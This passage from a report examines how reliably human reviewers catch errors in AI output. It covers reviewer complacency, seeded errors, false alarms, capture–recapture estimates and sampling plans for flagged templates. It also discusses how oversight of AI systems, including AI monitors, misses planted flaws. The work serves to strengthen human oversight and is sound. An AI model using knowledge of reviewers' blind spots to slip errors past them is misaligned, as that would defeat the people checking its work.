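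Nearly all the programmers did some checking of their own. But in 23 of the 71 cases they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work. In another five they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there, and in five more their test exposed the defect but they misread the result. A useful test for the refund error was to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the balance came to zero.

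Reviewers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed something. In 34 of 43 failed cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was more informative, as they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three quarters of respondents to a 2025 US survey said they check AI output at least sometimes, but this is not very reassuring when reviewers can miss a defect and still feel confident.

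After participants saw their results for the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. Practice may explain some of the increase. One participant suspected a trap after the first round and checked more thoroughly, but employees who review letters every week have less reason to do so.

### People overseeing agents

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that searches the web, with 12 participants in each. In the first, one task was to compare the cost of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets. The agent often failed to find the youth price and estimated it instead. This happened in six runs, and participants noticed in three.

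In the second study, participants judged finished answers using different summaries. They identified 39 percent of the wrong answers when a flowchart showed the agent's steps, and 65 percent when a list showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so some of the gap may come from differences in task difficulty. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

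The third study compared the agent's standard display with a new one based on that list. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to find errors with the new display and 271 with the standard one. Overall accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent. The published figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came entirely from two fewer false alarms. When they missed an error, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the standard one.

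| Study | Share of outputs with an error | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Two thirds, half of them silent | About 45% of silent defects |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | Two thirds | 39% to 65%, depending on the display |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Half | 54% with either display |

Errors were common in all these experiments, so the low-prevalence effect can't explain the low catch rates. The 60 percent used in this report's examples is therefore not especially pessimistic. But the researchers chose difficult cases, and the participants had little at stake. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt unimportant and that a serious one would have received more checking.

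Some reviewers miss errors because they could not have done the task themselves. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to people recruited online and to GPT-5-mini, a small model since overtaken by newer ones. The questions covered specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. The model was right on 69 percent of them, and the people's majority answer was right on 50 percent. The majority answer was right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions, which is less than a third of the model's errors.

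Xu and colleagues then showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for questions on which the model was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28 to 38 percent, mostly because they adopted correct suggestions. On questions the model got wrong, their accuracy did not improve significantly. Asking such reviewers to be more suspicious would not help much, because they lack the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

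### Rising approval of AI-written code

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) looked for complacency outside the laboratory, in 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects between January and July 2025. Each of the 400 reviewers had reviewed at least ten such submissions. On average, they approved 30.5 percent of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.6 percent in the second. Among the more active reviewers, approval rose from 28 percent in the first tenth of their reviews to 43 percent in the last.

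Approval rates alone can't show whether reviewers have become complacent or are receiving better code, because either change would raise them. Suppose that 29 percent of submissions are good, and that reviewers approve 80 percent of good submissions and 10 percent of bad ones. The approval rate would rise from about 30 percent to about 37 percent if the share of good submissions rose to 38 percent, or if reviewers began to approve 19 percent of the bad ones.

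Approval of human-written code showed no similar trend over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues also found that approval rose with a reviewer's experience but, after accounting for experience, hardly changed with the calendar date. This is some evidence against the explanation that the agents got better over those months. But each reviewer's experience grows with time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Experienced reviewers may also have learned to give the agents clearer instructions and so received better code.

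The reviewers' comments show no sign of growing complacency. They were about as long, as specific and as likely to request a change at the end as at the beginning. The study has no data on defects in the approved code, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that the code improved. The rise in approvals is a reason to measure the catch rate over time, but it is not evidence that the catch rate fell.

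### From images to letters

The shift in the threshold probably carries over from images to text, because it concerns the decision to report something and has appeared in tasks as different as mammography, face matching and spotting road hazards. In *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) list a repeated word in a carefully proofread email, lost keys and an overlooked motorcycle as everyday examples of looking without seeing.

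The finding that discrimination stays the same is less likely to carry over. In a search experiment, all the evidence is in the image. To judge a letter, a reviewer may have to open the customer's file, look up a rule or redo a sum. If reviewers stop doing this because they expect the letter to be correct, wrong and correct letters will look alike to them, and their d′ will also fall. Code reviewers can likewise stop running their own tests.

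People searching for a T know what they are looking for, whereas AI output can be wrong in ways nobody has listed. *Errors in visual search* found that people seem to miss clearly visible targets almost at random but miss some hard-to-see ones consistently. If the same is true of text, a second reader will often catch a misspelt name that the first one missed, but both will always miss an outdated rule if neither knows it has changed.

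The size of the effect is the most uncertain part. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2 to 5 percent of images, and none had them in less than 1 percent. In the running example, 0.1 percent of letters are wrong. In the experiments with AI output, at least half of the outputs had errors. None of these studies measured how often people catch errors in AI-written text when only one output in 1,000 is wrong, so an organisation has to measure its own catch rate. It should also expect that rate to be hard to improve, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as particularly stubborn.

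### What misses and false alarms do to the reported error rate

If a is the false-alarm rate, the share of letters that reviewers flag is on average

q = p × s + (1 − p) × a.

Suppose first that a second person removes every false alarm, so that the organisation reports p × s, the true error rate times the catch rate. If the true error rate stays at 0.1 percent while the catch rate falls from 89 to 60 percent, the reported rate falls from 0.089 to 0.060 percent. The AI's error rate appears to have fallen by a third, although only the reviewers have changed. If the true rate also rose by half, to 0.15 percent, the reported rate would be 0.090 percent, almost unchanged from the original 0.089.

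Real improvements can look bigger than they are. If the true error rate halves and reviewers catch a smaller share of errors because errors have become rarer, the reported rate falls by more than half. Fatigue can also distort comparisons between templates. If reviewers always read templates in the same order, the last ones will seem to have the fewest errors. Shuffling the letters spreads the effect evenly across templates.

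False alarms raise the reported error rate, and when errors are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber the real errors that reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 letters with a true error rate of 0.1 percent, a catch rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1.2 percent. On average, they flag 0.6 wrong letters and 12 correct ones, so about 95 percent of the flags are mistaken. If nobody confirms the flags, the reported error rate is 1.3 percent, 13 times the true rate. For real errors to make up half the flags, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.06 percent.

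The same arithmetic applies to cancer screening. According to Wolfe, three or four of every 1,000 women screened have cancer. If radiologists miss 30 percent of those cancers, they find about 2.5. Even if they wrongly recalled only 1 percent of the healthy women, they would raise ten false alarms for those 2.5 cancers.

False alarms also undermine the methods in earlier sections. If a team wrongly flags 1.2 percent of correct letters, a sample of 1,000 would almost always contain a flag even if every letter were correct, so a rule that requires a clean sample has to count only confirmed errors. Mistaken flags scattered across many templates would also hide the clustering of the real errors.

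In principle, the organisation can solve the equation for the true rate:

p = (q − a) / (s − a).

This works badly when a is larger than p. In the example, q is 1.28 percent and a is 1.22 percent. If the organisation believed a was 1.1 percent, it would estimate an error rate of 0.3 percent, three times the true rate. If it believed a was 1.3 percent, the estimate would be negative.

Having a second person examine every flagged letter is much safer, and in the example this means about 13 letters a week. About one in 20 of these letters is wrong, compared with one in 1,000 in the original sample, so the rarity of errors affects the second person less. But that person may still dismiss some real errors. If they confirm 90 percent of the real errors they see, the combined catch rate is 54 percent, and the organisation should use that figure for s.

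## What keeps reviewers able to catch rare errors?

Reviewers miss rare errors partly because they have learned to expect none. An organisation can change that expectation by placing known errors, called seeded errors, among the outputs under review. It can also use them to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Other possible remedies include adding a second reader, having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer, shortening sessions, offering rewards and using checklists, but the evidence for most of them is thinner. Nearly all the experiments used images rather than text.

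### Bursts of frequent errors

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, such as slowing the searchers down or having them work in pairs. According to Peltier and Becker, only one of the seven raised detection.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an experiment in which people searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2 percent of which contained a target, without learning whether their answers were right. Ten bursts of 40 images interrupted the search. Half of the images in each burst contained a target, and people received feedback on every image. With the bursts, people missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the frequent ones. But they also raised more false alarms, so their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) hardly changed. Two later studies, one with cancer-screening cytologists and one with airport screeners,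 found that bursts improved d′ as well.

It is unclear how long the benefit lasts. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* puts it at a few dozen images. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found no such fading when 803 people judged blocks of 80 pictures of skin lesions for cancer. After a block with feedback in which half the lesions were cancerous, people were more willing to report cancer throughout the next block, even if they did it a day or more later. But a reviewer may read far more than 80 letters between bursts.

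### Seeds scattered through the work

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in January 2026, tested whether known targets also help when they are scattered through the work. In the first of its four experiments, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. One block had 250 displays, 10 percent with a T, and gave no feedback. Another block added 50 displays with feedback. About half the students saw these in a burst. The rest saw them as scattered "probes", which all contained a T.

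The students found more of the Ts in the original 250 displays when the block included extra Ts. Probes worked about as well as a burst. False alarms stayed below 2.2 percent in every condition.

In the second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When all the probes contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter and no better at finding the other. When a letter appeared in a fifth of the probes, they got slightly better at finding it.

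In the third experiment, 32 students found 75.6 percent of targets with probes, up from 68.0 percent without them. Four fifths of the probes contained one letter and a fifth contained the other. Eye tracking suggested why the probes helped. Students looked first at shapes that resembled the more common letter, though they didn't examine more of each display. The share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8 to 12.5 percent, while the share they looked at but failed to recognise did not change reliably.

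The fourth experiment, with 81 students, compared probes with and without feedback. Detection of the more common probe letter rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent overall, and it rose even without feedback. Detection of the less common letter improved only with feedback. The researchers conclude that probes work mainly by making a target seem more common. They still recommend feedback because people otherwise miss about 30 percent of the probes, and unnoticed probes can't change expectations.

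Seeded errors therefore prepare reviewers for known kinds of error. If the seeds are wrong names and wrong sums, reviewers will probably get better at checking names and sums, but they may be no better at noticing that a template has started to give an outdated deadline. An organisation can't seed a fault it hasn't thought of. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that AI systems doing research are likely to make errors unlike human ones, so seeds that people invent may not resemble the errors that reviewers need to catch. Copies of errors found in real letters are more realistic, but they still cover only faults that someone has already found.

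Varied seeds might help reviewers catch more kinds of errors. In one of the 2007 experiments, seeing some tools often made people better at finding a different, rare tool, but seeing a water bottle in 44 percent of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1 percent. A wrong deadline and a wrong amount are alike in that a reviewer can find both by comparing the letter with the customer's file. Seeds that always require opening the file could build a habit that also exposes new errors, but the experiments did not test this with text.

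Another option is to teach reviewers what correct output looks like. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* reports that novices trained to recognise 14 categories of safe items instead of weapons could then search simulated baggage effectively. A reviewer who knows exactly what an appeal letter should contain may notice a new kind of error.

### When feedback helps

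Feedback after every decision makes people miss more rare targets, because most of it confirms that there was nothing to find. Feedback on bursts of frequent targets makes them miss fewer. Caruso and colleagues explain that people use the bursts to judge how common targets are overall. Reviewers likewise learn that errors do occur when they get feedback on a seed, an error planted in the output.

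In the same study, Wolfe found that feedback on a block with 50 percent cancers made people more willing to report cancer in the next block, while feedback on a block with 20 percent made them less willing. Blocks without feedback had no reliable effect on the next one. An organisation should therefore tell reviewers immediately when they have caught or missed a seed, but avoid confirming every correct letter.

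Making reviewers more willing to report errors does not require deceiving them. Schwark and colleagues did use deception. They falsely told people that they had missed targets, which raised detection but also caused more false alarms. In the breast-screening study described next, participants became more willing to report a target even though they knew that the researchers had inserted extra ones to make targets seem common.

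### Seeds against a second reader

Two radiologists in the Australian state of Victoria read each mammogram separately, and a third settles disagreements. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* examined whether the second radiologist's time would be better spent on inserted cases. In the alternative scheme, one person viewed each image and used the time saved to view many added images that all contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent.

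Two experiments tested inserted cases, using simulated targets and mostly student participants. In the one with letters on a noisy background, inserted cases probably raised detection, and there was weak evidence that they improved discrimination. In the one with blurred discs that resembled tumours, they again raised detection, but false alarms nearly tripled to about 20 percent and discrimination (d′) stayed the same. The researchers advised against a clinical trial.

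False alarms may explain why the probe experiments looked better. A T is easy to recognise once seen, so the main difficulty is finding it. A blurred disc can be hard to classify even when looked at directly, and expecting more tumours doesn't make it clearer. Seeds are likewise more promising for catching a wrong deadline than a misleading tone. At a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, reviewers of 1,000 letters would flag about 200 correct ones for a colleague to examine.

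Evidence on second readers is mixed. In the 2007 experiments, when one person missed a target, the partner tended to miss it too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) cites a later laboratory study in which pairs missed significantly fewer tumours than single readers, and an experiment in which misses fell when each person looked for a different type of target. One reviewer could similarly check deadlines and amounts while another checks names and legal grounds.

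Having a second reviewer read the same letter makes sense when each letter matters on its own, but reviewers detect a fault sooner if they read different letters. Suppose two reviewers each catch 60 percent of errors independently. Together they catch 84 percent, but they cover only half as many letters in the same working time. If single reviewers check 1 percent of letters, a fault produces an average of 167 wrong letters by the time one is caught. Pairs would check only 0.5 percent, and the average would rise to 238.

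### False threats at airports

Airports have used seeded errors for years. Threat image projection inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the X-rays of passengers' bags and notifies the screener afterwards that the threat was fictional. Many countries require it (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). At many airports under EU rules, screeners who catch too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

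In a study at one airport, screeners caught 88 percent of the projected threats. But 51 of the screeners rated 600 of the images and judged that 34 percent looked artificial in some respect or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 percent of threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8 percent of those projected into bags. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, they caught only about 82 percent of the others.

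It is hard to judge whether the practice improves detection of real threats, because performance data are classified. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that did not. Peltier and Becker, however, cite miss rates of up to 95 percent among baggage screeners. The conditions differed, but the contrast with 88 percent is a reason not to assume that people catch real threats as often as projected ones.

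### Deciding first and practising without help

A reviewer could work out the deadline and the amount from the customer's file before opening the letter. The AI's answer then can't influence the reviewer's, and a program can compare the two. The evidence that this helps is indirect. *EduPanel* (2026) studied an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts caught 44 percent of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of correct outputs. They revised 21 percent of their own ratings when the AI was wrong and 17 percent when it was right. They mostly kept their own ratings, which protects against bad advice but also means good advice is often ignored. The figures do not show how they would have responded if they had seen the AI's rating first.

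Hints can also draw attention away from other errors. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that people searching mammograms with computer prompts were more likely to misidentify a mass when it lay outside the prompt. Reviewers could avoid this by reading a letter once before they see which sentence an automated check has flagged.

Reviewers who always work with automated help may also lose the ability to work without it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites an observational study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before their hospitals introduced AI assistance and 22.4 percent afterward. Changes in patients or effort could explain part of the drop. Some professions require regular practice for this reason. US airline pilots, for example, must have made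 at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. A review team could have each person check a minimum number of letters without automated flags.

### Sessions, rewards and checklists

Breaks restored performance in Mackworth's radar research, which supports shorter sessions, but those experiments can't show how many letters a person should read before stopping. Making people take longer over each item is not a substitute for breaks. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect persisted despite several attempts to force a more thorough search, including delays before people could answer and live feedback on which areas they had not yet looked at.

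An organisation can use seeded errors to find out when its reviewers tire. If it plants 50 a week, half early in review sessions and half late, it can reliably detect a difference in catch rate after one week only if the difference is about 27 percentage points or more. After ten weeks, it can detect a difference of about nine points.

Rewards have helped in some experiments. Hadjipanayi and colleagues ran four online experiments, each with 36 people searching for three possible targets. In three of the experiments, participants also earned points towards a lottery. When rarer targets earned more points, people found them faster and missed fewer than when all targets earned the same. Rarity still had a stronger influence than reward. Earlier studies had mixed results on whether rewards restore detection of rare targets. A bonus for finding errors in letters would need a penalty for false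 alarms, or reviewers could profit by flagging everything.

A checklist can require reviewers to cite specific evidence, such as the deadline in the customer's file and the rule that sets it. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests checklists and manageable caseloads but gives no evidence of their effect. The wording of a checklist may matter. When Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, rare targets were no longer harder to find. When Gillies and Kosovicheva also asked whether that item really was the target, rare targets became harder to find again. Asking a reviewer to name the most doubtful sentence may therefore help little if the next question is simply whether it is wrong. Asking for the source that settles the matter is more promising, though these experiments did not test it.

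Reviewers can be tested with and without a checklist by using seeds, which are deliberately planted errors. If the checklist raises the catch rate from 60 to 80 percent, a test with 100 seeds in letters reviewed with it and 100 in letters reviewed without it would show a statistically significant difference nearly nine times in ten.

### Measuring the catch rate with seeds

Suppose an organisation plants 50 errors and reviewers catch 30. The estimated catch rate, s, is 60 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 46 to 72 percent. At a review rate of 1 percent, the average number of wrong letters up to the first catch could be from about 138 to 216. To narrow the interval to five percentage points either side, the organisation would need about 370 planted errors.

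This interval is calculated as if the seeds were independent. If the 50 seeds are ten copies each of five kinds of error, reviewers may catch nearly all of one kind and none of another. With a correlation of 0.3 within each kind, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 50 seeds give about as much information as 14 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 35 to 81 percent. Adding seeds of new kinds would narrow it more than adding copies of the same five.

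Gan and Gan recommend placing seeds among cases that someone has already verified and recording false alarms too, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise appear perfect. Suppose the reviewers who caught 30 of the 50 seeds also wrongly flag 6 of 500 verified letters, or 1.2 percent. The formulas in the previous section give a threshold k of 2.26 and a d′ of 2.26 + 0.25, or about 2.5. These reviewers can tell wrong letters from correct ones fairly well but demand a lot of evidence before flagging a letter, so bursts or rewards may help them more than training would. If their d′ were low, better training, access to sources or different reviewers might help more.

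A test with planted errors measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error it contains. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, both factual mistakes and omissions. A test with only factual mistakes would not have measured how well the physicians caught omissions. Planting errors in letters also doesn't test whether reviewers would notice a faulty source, unless the organisation plants the same error in the copy of the source that reviewers consult.

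*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the whole chain of checks by counting the planted flaws that neither AI monitors nor people catch. For the letters, this means planting errors before the automated check runs. If the check flags 30 of 50 planted errors and reviewers catch 18 of those 30, reviewers have caught 60 percent of the errors flagged for them, but only 36 percent of all the planted errors have been caught through its flags.

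### Estimating missed errors from two readers

Capture–recapture estimates the number of missed errors without planting any. Biologists use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them, and checking what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose two reviewers separately read the 1,000 flagged letters from the earlier example. Reviewer A finds 24 errors, reviewer B finds 20, and 12 of these are the same. A has found 12 of B's 20 errors, or 60 percent. If the two work independently, A's 24 errors should also be about 60 percent of the total, which gives

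24 × 20 / 12 = 40 errors.

Together they have found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 errors, so about eight remain. With so few errors, the estimated total is typically off by about five. A random sample of 1,000 letters, with one error on average, is much too small for this method. Even a year of weekly samples would contain only about 52 errors.

The estimate is too low if both reviewers overlook the same errors. Suppose the letters also contain 20 references to a rule that neither reviewer knows is outdated. The three counts and the estimate of 40 stay the same, but the true total is 60.

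Differences in difficulty have a similar effect. Suppose there are 100 errors, and each reviewer catches 90 percent of the 50 easy ones and 30 percent of the 50 hard ones. Each reviewer finds about 60, and 45 of those are the same, so together they find 75 and miss 25. The formula gives a total of 80, which implies that they missed only five. If the reviewers divide the error types between them, they share few finds, and the estimate tends to be too high.

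*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) gives an example of a blind spot that AI reviewers share. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Comparing the systems' findings could not have revealed those seven, which were known only because Litvak had planted them. Seeding and capture–recapture therefore complement each other, since two readers can find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, though both methods miss an unplanted error that no reader recognises.

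### What the remedies cost

If reading time is fixed, each seed takes the place of a real letter. The average number of wrong letters per fault is 1/(f × s), where f is the review rate and s is the catch rate. A remedy that lowers f therefore has to raise s by at least the same factor to keep that average from rising. The table starts from a catch rate of 60 percent and assumes that every reading takes equally long.

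| Remedy | Extra readings per 1,000 letters | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 50 seeded errors | 50 | 63% |
| Seeds as frequent as in the probe experiment | 200 | 72% |
| Bursts as frequent as in the 2007 experiment | 400 | 84% |
| A second reader for every letter | 1,000 | 120%, which is impossible |

Deciding first has the same problem if it doubles the time per letter. But where reviewers catch only 10 percent of a certain kind of error, a remedy that doubles the time lets them catch more of those errors per hour once it raises that share above 20 percent. That share must be measured on real errors, because it may rise less for them than for seeded errors.

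A seeded error can also reach a customer. An organisation that plants 50 a week and fails to remove one in 1,000 would send out two or three a year. It can reduce this risk by placing seeds only in copies that the review software displays and the mailing system cannot send. Seeds planted before the automated check pass through more of the system, so they need stronger safeguards. The organisation also has to exclude all seeds from its error statistics, because 30 caught seeds would far outnumber the real errors reviewers find in a normal week, which is one at most.

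Reviewers may learn to recognise the seeds by an odd customer name, a repeated mistake or a style unlike the AI's. If 1,050 letters include 50 seeds and one real error, a reviewer who looked only for seeds could catch 98 percent of the wrong letters and still miss the real error. Using each seed only once makes seeds harder to recognise. The organisation can also compare catch rates for old and newly designed seeds. A much lower rate for the new ones would suggest that reviewers have learned the old set.

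## What should happen when a check finds an error?

Suppose a reviewer finds a letter that gives the wrong appeal deadline. When errors cluster, correcting that letter is not enough, because the error is evidence about every letter in its group. Correcting it would be enough if errors were independent, since by Mood's theorem the error would then be no evidence about the unread letters.

### What one error reveals about its group

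The beta-binomial model shows how strong that evidence is. With the earlier values, an error rate p of 0.1 percent and a within-group correlation ρ of 0.1, α is 0.009 and β is 8.991. The chance that the next letter is wrong is α/(α + β). Each wrong letter already read from the group adds 1 to α, and each correct one adds 1 to β. After one error, the chance is 1.009/10, or about 10 percent. If the next 20 letters are all correct, it falls to 1.009/30, or about 3.4 percent, still about 34 times the original rate.

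In general, the chance after one error and k correct letters is

[ρ + p(1 − ρ)] / (1 + kρ).

| ρ | Right after the error | After 20 more correct letters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 3.4% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 4.5% |

The first figure is close to ρ. The second hardly depends on ρ once ρ exceeds 0.1, because 20 correct letters are stronger evidence when letters in a group resemble each other. For any ρ above zero, the chance returns to 0.1 percent only after 999 correct letters. A template that produces 100 letters a week would take ten weeks to produce that many.

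With other patterns of error, the same 20 correct letters would lead to different conclusions. Suppose 1 percent of templates have a fault that spoils 10 percent of their letters, and all other templates are free of errors. One error then proves that the template is faulty, and the chance of an error in the next letter stays at 10 percent however many correct letters follow. But if half of all errors are scattered and the other half come from faults that spoil every second letter, 20 correct letters almost rule out a fault in the template.

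All these figures assume that the error is real and that reviewers recognise every error in later letters. If only one flag in 20 is real, as in the earlier example, an unconfirmed flag raises the chance that the next letter contains an error to about 0.6 percent, instead of 10 percent. If reviewers miss 40 percent of errors, 20 apparently correct letters provide only about as much evidence as 12 letters checked without misses, and the chance falls only to about 4.6 percent.

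Deming's rule, which compares the cost of a check with the cost of a missed error, can now lead to different decisions for the template and the stream. If a check costs $0.25, a missed error costs $100 and reviewers catch 60 percent of errors, reading every letter is worth the cost when more than 0.42 percent of letters are wrong. The error rate for the whole stream is well below that threshold. The rate for a template with one confirmed error is far above it, and would stay above it until reviewers had read more than 200 correct letters, so they should read all 100 of that week's letters from the template.

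### Searching the neighbours of an error

Biologists who count rare birds also search more thoroughly where they have found one. Thompson (1989), in *Adaptive Cluster Sampling*, turned this habit into a sampling method with known properties. For letters, it works as follows:

1. Define in advance which letters are neighbours of each other.
2. Draw a random sample and read it.
3. Whenever a letter is wrong, read all its neighbours.
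4. If any of those are wrong, read their neighbours too, and continue until every newly read letter is correct.

The wrong letters that lead to one another form a network, and the correct letters around them are its edge. The workload is hard to predict. In Thompson's example of counting objects on a grid of 400 squares, an initial sample of 10 squares grew to 45.

The search is designed to find errors, so the share of wrong letters among all letters read is a biased estimate of the error rate. In case B of the running example, two templates have 50 wrong letters each. Suppose reviewers draw 1,000 of the 100,000 letters, catch every error, and read the whole template whenever they find one. For each bad template, the initial draw has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5 percent, chance of including at least one wrong letter.

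| Bad templates found | Probability | Letters read | Errors found | Plain average | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| One | 48% | about 1,100 | 50 | 4.6% | 0.13% |
| Both | 16% | about 1,200 | 100 | 8.4% | 0.25% |

The plain averages, weighted by their probabilities, come to 3.5 percent, 35 times the true error rate. The corrected estimate divides each network's errors by the chance of finding that network. One bad template therefore counts as 50/0.395, or about 127 errors in 100,000 letters. Over many samples, the corrected estimates average 0.1 percent, the true rate. The calculation excludes correct letters that reviewers read only because they were neighbours.

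A simpler remedy is for the organisation to estimate its error rate from the randomly sampled letters alone and use the search only to find and correct errors. PNNL's *Adaptive Cluster Sampling for Estimating a Mean* points out that the ordinary average is unbiased if it uses only the initial random sample.

Using the initial sample alone would lose little precision. In this example, its estimate is typically off by 0.10 percentage points, compared with 0.09 for the corrected estimate. Thompson found that the method gains most when counts vary widely within a network. In one tightly clustered population, it was 2.8 to 13.9 times as efficient as a simple random sample of equal expected size. With yes-or-no data, it did worse than simple random sampling unless the initial sample covered at least an eighth of the population.

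Reading the edge also takes time. *Two-stage sequential sampling* (2005) says that edge units have limited the method's efficiency, and proposes a design that does not use neighbourhoods. In case B, each network's edge is the template's 50 correct letters, which reviewers have to read to find the 50 wrong ones.

### What counts as a neighbour

Neighbours can be linked by something other than distance. Thompson allows any relationship that is mutual and does not depend on what the sample shows, and mentions the sexual partners of people with an infection as an example. Reviewers who choose the neighbours only after seeing an error can still find more errors, but they can't calculate the corrected weights.

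Two letters could count as neighbours if they share a template and a week, or if they cite the same source document. A shared source can extend the search from one template to another. For example, if a wrong letter cites an outdated fee table, reviewers check a letter from a second template that cites the same table. If that letter is wrong too, they read the rest of the letters from the second template.

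A property that nearly all letters share, such as the model version, is too broad, because reviewers would have to read the entire week's output after every error. They can instead read a fixed number of letters drawn at random from that group, which helps to show whether the fault extends beyond the template.

A single missed error can end the search too early if reviewers check only the letters the system wrote immediately before and after each wrong one they find. Reading every letter made from the same template is safer, because each of the other wrong letters gives reviewers another chance to find an error.

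### Dodge's continuous plan

A search covers letters that already exist, while Harold Dodge's 1943 continuous sampling plan changes the review rate for later ones. Under the plan, as described in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011), inspectors check every item until i in a row are correct, then check only a fraction f. When they find an error, they return to checking every item.

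If errors are independent, a period of full checking lasts on average

u = [1 − (1 − p)^i] / [p(1 − p)^i]

items, and a period of sampling lasts v = 1/(f × p) items. The share of all items that inspectors check is therefore (u + fv)/(u + v).

If inspectors correct every error they find, the plan limits the average share of wrong items that go out, whatever the error rate p. With an f of 1 percent, keeping this share at or below 0.1 percent requires an i of about 2,630. At the example's normal error rate, each error found during sampling would then require the reviewers to check about 12,900 consecutive letters, which would take them 13 weeks. In the long run, they would read 12 percent of all letters instead of 1 percent.

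The plan's guarantee depends on reviewers catching every error. If they check every letter but catch only 60 percent of the errors, a fault that spoils 1 percent of letters would still leave 0.4 percent wrong, four times the promised limit.

Clustering also weakens the guarantee. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit if error rates change over time, but a higher one. The worst case is a process that makes only correct letters during full checking and only wrong ones during sampling. On average, 99 wrong letters would go out before reviewers drew one, and 2,630 correct letters would follow, so the limit is 99/2,730, or 3.6 percent. Hryniewicz notes a common objection that this case is hardly realistic, since errors would have to start and stop exactly when the checking changes. The error rate from an actual fault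 would probably fall between the two limits.

Later plans don't return to full checking after every error. One returns only if a second error appears within the next k checks, where k is usually equal to i. That would hardly help with the letters, where k would be 2,630, because that many checks contain another error 93 percent of the time even when nothing has changed. Another version also checks the next four items immediately. Checking four letters from the same template would be better, because it would have a 76 percent chance of revealing a fault that spoils half the template's letters, at a catch rate of 60 percent.

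Other plans change the review rate gradually instead of jumping between sampling and checking everything. *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* (Mikami, 1956) describes a plan that raises the rate one level after an error and lowers it one level after a run of clean samples. The highest level can be below 100 percent.

For AI output, applying Dodge's rule only to the affected group is more practical. After confirming an error, reviewers could read every new letter from the template that produced it until they find no errors in 49 in a row. If they catch 60 percent of wrong letters, a template that gets 10 percent of letters wrong would pass this test about 5 percent of the time. If reviewers find another error, they should look for the cause instead of restarting the count, because with unlimited restarts the same template would pass after about 330 letters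 on average.

### Normal, tightened and reduced inspection

ISO 2859-1, an international standard for acceptance sampling, adjusts inspection from batch to batch. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999) lists data, records and administrative procedures among its uses. Its three levels differ in sample size or strictness. For batches of 1,201 to 3,200 items and a quality limit of 1.5 percent, *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives these rules:

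- Normal: check 125 items and accept at most five errors.
- Tightened: check 125 items and accept at most three.
- Reduced: check 50 items and accept at most three.

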